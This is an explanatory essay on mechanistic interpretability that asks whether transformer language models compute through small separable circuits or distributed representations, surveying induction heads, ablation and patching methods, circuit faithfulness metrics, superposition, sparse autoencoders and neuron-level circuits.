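# Do transformers compute with separable circuits or through distributed representations?

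## What "separable" and "distributed" mean in a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. It computes these scores using millions or billions of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure the weights carry out. Some expect a given behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase, to come from a small mechanism that they can find, describe and remove. Others think the network spreads the computation so widely that no part has a distinct function.

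The architecture offers some obvious candidates for parts. For each token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, call the running sum the residual stream. Writing $r_i$ for the stream after layer $i$, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ for what the two halves of that layer add:

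$$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

The term $a_i$ comes from attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A layer has several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at every earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head "attends" to that position, or copies from it. A separate set of weights determines what it copies. The term $m_i$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately through a bank of hidden units called MLP neurons. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

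Since every part adds its output to the same stream, any part can affect any later one. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with parts as nodes and the routes between them as edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Its example is a set of 26 heads in the small language model GPT-2 that picks the right name to finish a sentence. Circuits are supposed to be small, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) puts their usual size at no more than 5% of the model.

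### The induction head

The best-known circuit has only two parts. When a model reaches the second A in a text of the form "A B … A", where A might be a first name and B a surname, the right guess for what comes next is B.

At B, a "previous-token head" in an early layer copies information about the previous token into B's residual stream, marking that A came just before. At the second A, an "induction head" in a later layer computes a query from A, which best matches the key at B because of that mark. The head attends to B, copies it, and so raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues checked that this also works on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing which words tend to go together can't help. So the head applies a general rule rather than relying on a stored table of word pairs.

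If this account is right, a one-layer model should have no induction heads, because an attention score depends only on what the streams at two positions contain, and in the first layer B's stream has no trace of A yet. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found none in their one-layer models. They then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, doing the work of a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning (the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text), which they had barely shown before, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual.

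Researchers have found induction heads in nearly every transformer they have checked. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and saw the heads form abruptly early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) predicts when they form from batch size and context size alone, regardless of model size. The usual test feeds a model a random sequence twice and measures how much attention a head gives, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current one the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in all eight small open models it covers, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova,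 2024) found that about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98.

This evidence is limited because the models are small by 2026 standards and the score measures an attention pattern, which Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge is a proxy. Showing that a head works by the two-part mechanism requires examining the head itself more closely.

### Ablation and patching

A head with the right attention pattern might still contribute nothing to the output, so one has to intervene on it to find out. Ablation does this by replacing a part's output with a fixed value and seeing what changes. Wang and colleagues found that using zero, the simplest choice, gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the average output as a constant. They instead used the average over a set of comparable sentences, which removes the information that varies between the sentences but keeps what they share.

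Crosbie and Shutova ablated the top-scoring 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B in this second way. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences by whether they repeat a pair of letters, given ten labelled examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. When they instead left the top-scoring heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed a similar token earlier, accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the damage seems to come from losing the induction pattern rather than something else those heads do.

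It is much less clear how much in-context learning in general depends on induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads in 12 models with "function-vector heads", whose outputs encode which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. The two kinds of head have somewhat similar scores, so ablating one kind may also remove some of the other. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as little accuracy on tasks taught by example as they did from random ablations. Olsson and colleagues had used "in-context learning" to mean something partly different, the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads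 in all but the smallest models.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that models rely more on induction heads when they gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly, though function-vector heads still matter more on tasks taught by example. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on one synthetic prediction task. These results suggest that induction heads have a specific function whose importance varies with the task and the model. However, a large effect from ablating a head doesn't prove that the computation happens only there. In the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the top induction head cut a copying score by 1.41, while ablating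 the MLP in the same layer cut it by 2.16.

Ablation is also imprecise, because the stream at one position may carry the language of the text, the topic and the fact in question at once, and ablating a part of the model can damage any of them. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the output of, say, one MLP layer. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite that layer's output with the saved one, and check how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Everything the two prompts have in common stays constant, so any change must concern the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead pick out the parts that handle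 language.

The direction of the copying affects which parts an experiment identifies. "Noising" puts activations from an altered prompt into a normal run and tests whether a part is necessary. "Denoising" puts normal activations into the altered run and tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the answer. Noising one changes nothing because the other still works, so an experimenter who only noises single heads will miss both. Denoising either head restores the behaviour, which identifies both. If the model instead needs both heads at once, they can be identified by noising single heads but not by denoising them one at a time.

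### Grading a circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit they ablate everything else and see how much of the behaviour survives. This is faithfulness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average score on the task, usually the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. For example, if the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 3.4, faithfulness is 3.4/4.0 = 0.85. A value below 1 means the circuit lacks some parts that help. Values above 1 can occur when the circuit leaves out parts that push against the right answer.

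A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. Arora and colleagues test this by ablating the circuit and computing the same fraction for what remains, which should be 0. If the invented model still scored 3.0 without its circuit, that fraction would be 0.75, and the circuit would be faithful but far from complete. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Slaying the Hydra* that a high faithfulness score shows what a circuit can support, but the intact model may hardly depend on that circuit, because other parts can make up for its loss (self-repair).

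*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) adds two tests. Consistency is whether the same parts recur across different examples of one task. Specificity is whether ablating a task's circuit harms performance on that task more than on others.

### Three meanings of "distributed"

The other side of the dispute needs as much care, because people use "distributed" for at least three different situations:

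- One concept is spread over many units.
- One unit serves many concepts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.
- Several parts perform one function, either by each doing a share of it or by standing in for one another.

The term "distributed" goes back to the neural-network research of the 1980s. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, start from the opposite scheme, "local" representation, which uses one computing element for each entity. They remark that this scheme is so natural that many people assume it is the best way to use a network of such elements. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, instead treats a concept as a pattern of activity across a network. Arora and colleagues credit Paul Smolensky, also in 1986, with the point that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with its individual neurons.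 Researchers of that period normally used "distributed" to mean both that each item is a pattern over many units and that each unit takes part in many items. Whether several parts perform the same function is a separate matter, since two attention heads could each have only one easily described job and still have the same one.

Later work has supported the 1980s picture at least in part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, since researchers have found both polysemantic neurons and polysemantic heads.

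A computation can have separable parts even when its representations are distributed across neurons. Suppose two neurons represent "plural" along the direction (1,1) and "past tense" along (1,−1). If plural has strength 3 and past tense has strength 1, the neurons' activations are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. Each activation depends on both concepts, but half the sum of the activations is 3, the strength of plural, and half the difference is 1, the strength of past tense. If past tense rises to 3, the activations become 6 and 0, and half their sum is still 3. A later component that reads half the sum therefore gets the strength of plural, whatever the strength of past tense.

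Whether the two concepts look separable depends on what the experimenter ablates. Setting the first neuron to zero in the original case leaves activations of 0 and 2, which decode as plural 1 and past tense −1. Both values are now wrong, so the concepts look inseparable. Removing the (1,−1) component instead leaves activations of 3 and 3, which eliminates tense and keeps plural intact.

A distributed representation allows separate computation but does not guarantee it. The example works because the two directions are perpendicular. Two neurons have no room for a third perpendicular direction, so a third concept would have to overlap with the others, as the superposition hypothesis supposes happens in real networks. Neurons that cannot go below zero can also cause errors. With plural at 1 and past tense at 3, the activations should be 4 and −2, but they come out as 4 and 0, and both concepts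 then read as 2.

The induction head gives a real example of how a circuit of two separable parts can run on a distributed representation. The previous-token head marks B by adding a vector to the residual stream, and the later head's weights can pick out that vector even if it doesn't lie along a single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so heads can easily write to different subspaces without interfering.

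"Transformers compute with separable circuits" is therefore more than one claim. Someone who believes it in full holds four things, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open:

1. **The behaviour has a circuit.** A small subgraph reproduces most of the behaviour when everything else is ablated, which is what faithfulness measures.
2. **The circuit is specific to the behaviour.** A set of general-purpose parts that every task needs could be perfectly faithful and still fail here.
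3. **The circuit's units are meaningful.** Each has a role that one can describe, as "previous-token head" describes one. No formula settles this, and polysemantic units count against it.
4. **Removing the circuit removes the behaviour.** This fails if other parts can do the same work once the circuit is gone.

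## Circuits for single behaviours, and whether each belongs to one task

The most studied circuit in a language model is the set of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, Mary, a task known as indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56.

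### How GPT-2 small gets to "Mary"

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the heads do much the same:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads, together with the previous-token heads they rely on, supply the same information by another route, attending to "went", the word after the first "John".
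2. At the final "to", four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the end of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", use the information in their queries. It steers their attention away from John, so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of her name.
4. Negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model against confident mistakes.

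The seventh class, backup name movers, takes over when the ordinary name movers are ablated.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Activation patching measures a head's total effect, including its effects through other heads. To find which heads feed directly into which, they devised path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced a head's output along one route, such as its route to the logits, with its output when the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the gap between Mary's logit and John's shrank, the head had been contributing through that route. Patching the routes to the logits identified three name movers and two negative name movers. Patching the routes into the name movers' queries identified the S-inhibition heads, and going back one more step identified the duplicate-token and induction heads.

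They also tested the role they had assigned to each class of heads. If a name mover attended entirely to one name, that name would be among the five tokens it favoured most more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. To see what the early heads pass on, they swapped in outputs from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Swapping in different names at the same positions did less than 8% as much. So the early heads mostly pass on the position of John's name rather than the name itself.

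The circuit's faithfulness is 87%, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well on this measure. Wang and colleagues therefore used a demanding test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should both get worse together if the circuit is complete. This happened when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for heads that would maximise the difference between the two, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. The model evidently has other ways to do the task. The circuit did better on minimality, the test of whether every part is needed. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter, though in some cases by only about 1% of the margin.

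The largest gap is the role of the MLPs, which the researchers left running while they studied the heads. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of those together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore form a circuit for the task only if the MLPs are left running. Wang and colleagues also say they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

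Perhaps the best evidence for their account is that it correctly predicts a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating Mary's name should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit.

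### What a faithfulness score depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the 87% depends heavily on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence (resample ablation) instead of an average, and fell again when they ablated at every position in the text. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

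The measured match between circuit and model also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Averaging the scores first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The second method also gave much higher figures on the real data. Percentages for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

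The problem gets worse outside toy tasks. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, including questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. On one question, the full model scored −0.04, the corrupted prompt used as the baseline scored −0.16 and the circuit scored 0.10, which gave a faithfulness of 2.15. The paper proposes a score between 0 and 1 that falls as the circuit departs from the model in either direction, and this circuit gets 0 on it. The results are still encouraging for circuits, since on average 1.3% of a model's connections could recover about 60% of its performance on an MMLU question.

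Miller and colleagues don't think there is one correct way to ablate. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, while replacing its contents with those from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Once they decided this and used the matching ablation, three automatic search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

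*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small study, found the same ambiguity in a trained model. Setting 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect. Their activations barely changed from question to question, so the model needed these neurons even though they carried no information about the particular city.

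A good score also needs a baseline for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people and, using standard statistics, found "brain activity" related to the emotions in the pictures. The paper tests simple classifiers trained to detect from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned features.

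*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* relies on earlier work with toy networks for its evidence about circuits, since neither experiment examines them. The danger seems smaller for the name circuit, because an untrained network can't complete the sentences. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks and reporting how often they do as well as the trained one. This doesn't take much compute, so circuit researchers have little excuse for skipping it.

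### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these had, on average, 536 possible interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

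These networks aren't transformers, and the effect of scale is unclear. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logic functions at once, which is closer to a language model's situation, the number fell.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied the question in real language models, the Pythia series from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, a task that induction heads perform, and the researchers varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits with an automatic method that deletes connections one at a time if the output hardly changes. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from equally common words shared only 38.5% of their combined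 connections. Yet circuits found on common words mostly worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that recurred under most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

This suggests a real mechanism at the centre, surrounded by interchangeable connections, some of which the search method keeps more or less by chance. The previous-token and induction heads were almost entirely in the common part. It would then be reasonable to speak of "the induction mechanism", but not to treat any one list of connections as the circuit. However, the result may not generalise, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own alternative circuits were not interchangeable in function.

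Yavuz found alternatives among single neurons too. Models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question about the hero often made the model prefer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where this switch occurred, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could cause it alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer.

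Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat two mechanisms as one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and these high scores would not have shown that it combined two mechanisms. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

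Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two names and sentences with three. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, which could simply mean that one mechanism contains the other. In the other 7, which included variants of indirect object identification, neither circuit worked on the other variant. "Indirect object identification" may therefore be a label for several mechanisms, of which Wang and colleagues described the one that handles their 15 sentence templates.

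### Do different tasks use different parts?

Earlier studies, as Li and Subramani summarise them, suggest that circuits do not each belong to a single task, because different tasks share parts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that in GPT-2 medium the circuit for the name task shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found a common sub-circuit for continuing different kinds of sequence, such as numerals and months. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found that similar operations for editing strings of text had overlapping circuits, and that they could combine circuits to carry out more complex operations.

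All three groups took shared parts as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that two tasks may share a part only because every task needs it. To rule this out, one has to look at unrelated tasks. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions.

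They ranked the model's parts by importance on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10%. Patching every part separately would have been too slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients, using two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of its examples. They measured consistency as the share of each example's top 10% that belonged to this circuit. They measured specificity as the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it lost when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. They did this once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons.

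| Parts | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur from example to example, but ablating another task's circuit harms a task about as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but hardly recur. On most tasks, ablating the few neurons that do recur did far more harm than ablating random ones. Perhaps these few handle what all examples of a task have in common, while the rest handle the particular numbers or facts in each example. The name task is an exception, as ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This would be expected if attention heads do most of the computation for that task, as Wang and colleagues found.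 In one Gemma model, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

Much of the low specificity of the larger parts comes from the MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, these blocks are about 4% of the parts but up to 41% of a circuit, and in the two Gemma models they make up more than 90% of the circuits from EAP-IG. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and ablating all of them at once is likely to damage any task. Li and Subramani separately examined the parts that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. These were clearly specific only for addition, where ablating them removed 95% of accuracy on that task and 25% on the others.

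This is consistent with the finding by Rai and colleagues that a circuit for addition fails on questions about boxes. Two tasks can share some parts while each also needs parts of its own. Neither task's circuit will then be sufficient for the other task, but ablating the shared parts will break both tasks.

The two methods also disagreed about which parts matter, which is more awkward for circuit research. For the same task and model, their circuits of heads and blocks had an average overlap of only 0.23 (the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either). The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The contrast between blocks and neurons held under both methods, which makes it more reliable than the list of parts in any particular circuit.

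A group of parts in a transformer can serve one task (functional modularity) without sitting together or having its strongest connections within itself (structural modularity). Makou and colleagues cite Liu and others (2025), who found that the neurons that process rare words in Pythia and GPT-2 act together but are scattered through the model rather than forming a separate module. Transformers can also develop separate groups of parts when a task calls for them. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. In six of the trained models, ablation showed that the two rules relied on different groups of parts.

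Li and Subramani suggest that reuse might be seen as a strength rather than a failure to find the right circuit. Training may favour general operations, such as looking up an item in the prompt, that a model can apply to new tasks. The evidence for this is stronger for attention heads than for MLP blocks. According to Makou and colleagues, Dutta and others (2024) found that Llama-2-7B uses the same induction-like heads for several stages of a reasoning problem. In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and two of them attended to the relevant words in every task. The other 14 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks. The neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped, except for the two halves of ARC, so two tasks may well use the same block for different operations. If reuse is how models generalise, heavy reuse on one task should predict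 success on related ones, but Li and Subramani leave this question for future work.

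## Superposition and the choice of units

Li and Subramani got different answers depending on whether they ablated whole blocks or single neurons. Whether a transformer looks separable therefore depends partly on what one counts as a part. Heads and MLP blocks are convenient units, but a whole block is unlikely to have a function that can be described in a sentence, though a single neuron might. For most of the past decade, however, many interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit, mainly because of the superposition hypothesis.

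### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from Anthropic and Harvard, shows how a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose five features have to share two dimensions. The network can space their directions evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart, so that feature $k$ has the direction $w_k = (\cos 72k^\circ, \sin 72k^\circ)$. It stores an input by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength $x_k$. A later layer then reads feature $i$ by measuring how far the sum $h$ points along $w_i$, adding a constant $b$ (the bias) and replacing any negative result with zero:

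$$h = \sum_k x_k w_k, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + b)$$

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, its reading before the bias is 1. Its two neighbours each have a reading of cos 72° = 0.31, although neither is active. The two features on the far side each have a reading of cos 144° = −0.81, which the cut-off turns into zero. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' false readings. It also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69, but the network can correct that by scaling everything up. So two dimensions can represent five features, as long as only one is active at a time.

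If features 1 and 3 are active together, feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, or 0.62 in total. The bias removes only half of this, so feature 2 has a value of 0.31 when it should be zero. Features 1 and 3 also interfere with each other, so each ends up at 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes zero. The later layer therefore detects feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about one input in a thousand. If each is active on 30% of inputs, this happens on 47% of them. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for rare features, and the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* switch to it abruptly as features become rarer. Real models have room for more features, because the number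 of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and each leak can be much smaller.

Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, since a layer with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. But it is only one possible explanation. The two neurons that carried plural and past tense were polysemantic without superposition, because a rotation of the axes would separate the two concepts completely. A neuron can also look polysemantic because it detects a single property the researcher hasn't thought of.

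Early evidence from language models was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect features from a few neurons at a time, sometimes only one. In early layers, many features seemed to be in superposition across combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

No rotation can separate features that are in superposition, because there are more of them than there are axes. Anthropic's answer was to learn the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE takes a vector of activations $x$ and computes a much longer vector $f$, nearly all of whose entries are zero, then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

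$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $g$ sets most entries to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature. In the example above, a successful SAE would turn the two activations back into five numbers, usually with only one above zero. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates the MLP's computation as well as describing the result.

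Anthropic researchers used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. Lindsey and others (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features are meaningful units, since the intervention had the effect expected from their labels.

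It is less clear how much of the model such graphs capture. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit that runs through several layers needs several SAEs, which could worsen the predictions further. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct appears in the circuit as an "error" node, which may affect the model's answer but has no description.

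The dictionary of features also depends on the researcher's choices. In a larger SAE, one feature may split into several narrower ones. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to fire on "snake" because a snake feature fires instead. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds can also learn partly different features. These differences make it hard to tell which dictionary, if any, lists the model's own units.

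Some features may not be single directions. A model might represent the days of the week as points round a circle, since Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. An SAE could describe the circle only by cutting it into several features, and its list of features wouldn't show that they belong together. *Methodological disaster zone*, a blog post from Stanford, also points out a practical problem: SAEs do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, which tests methods for detecting concepts and steering a model's output.

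### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers stopped using neurons as units partly because earlier comparisons measured the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. By that point, a weight matrix has mixed the activations into the smaller residual stream. Using the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives neurons a special status that the output's coordinates lack. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP, which takes less compute to estimate each neuron's effect, closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

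The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Attention heads kept running throughout, so these neurons are not the whole mechanism, just as Wang and colleagues' 26 heads were not.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the model. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons. The intermediate step therefore does not seem to be an artefact of Anthropic's dictionaries. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits rarely recur from one example to the next, so such a circuit may explain a single answer better than it explains a task.

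Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, makes a broader claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%.

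They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its firings by the role they played. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were "genuinely polysemantic". AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only that description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

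The sparsity figure depends on which neurons one counts. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that Goodfire left alone the "shared expert", which processes every token. When its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

inneratom-ai also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could read a circuit of that size. But keeping every prediction almost unchanged is much more demanding than preserving one choice between "does" and "do", so these counts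 don't contradict the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. They suggest that readable neurons could make single behaviours tractable long before anyone can follow everything a model does with a token.

We also need to know which texts the descriptions work on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). This seems right, because descriptions are most useful when we can't predict what the model will do from the prompt alone.

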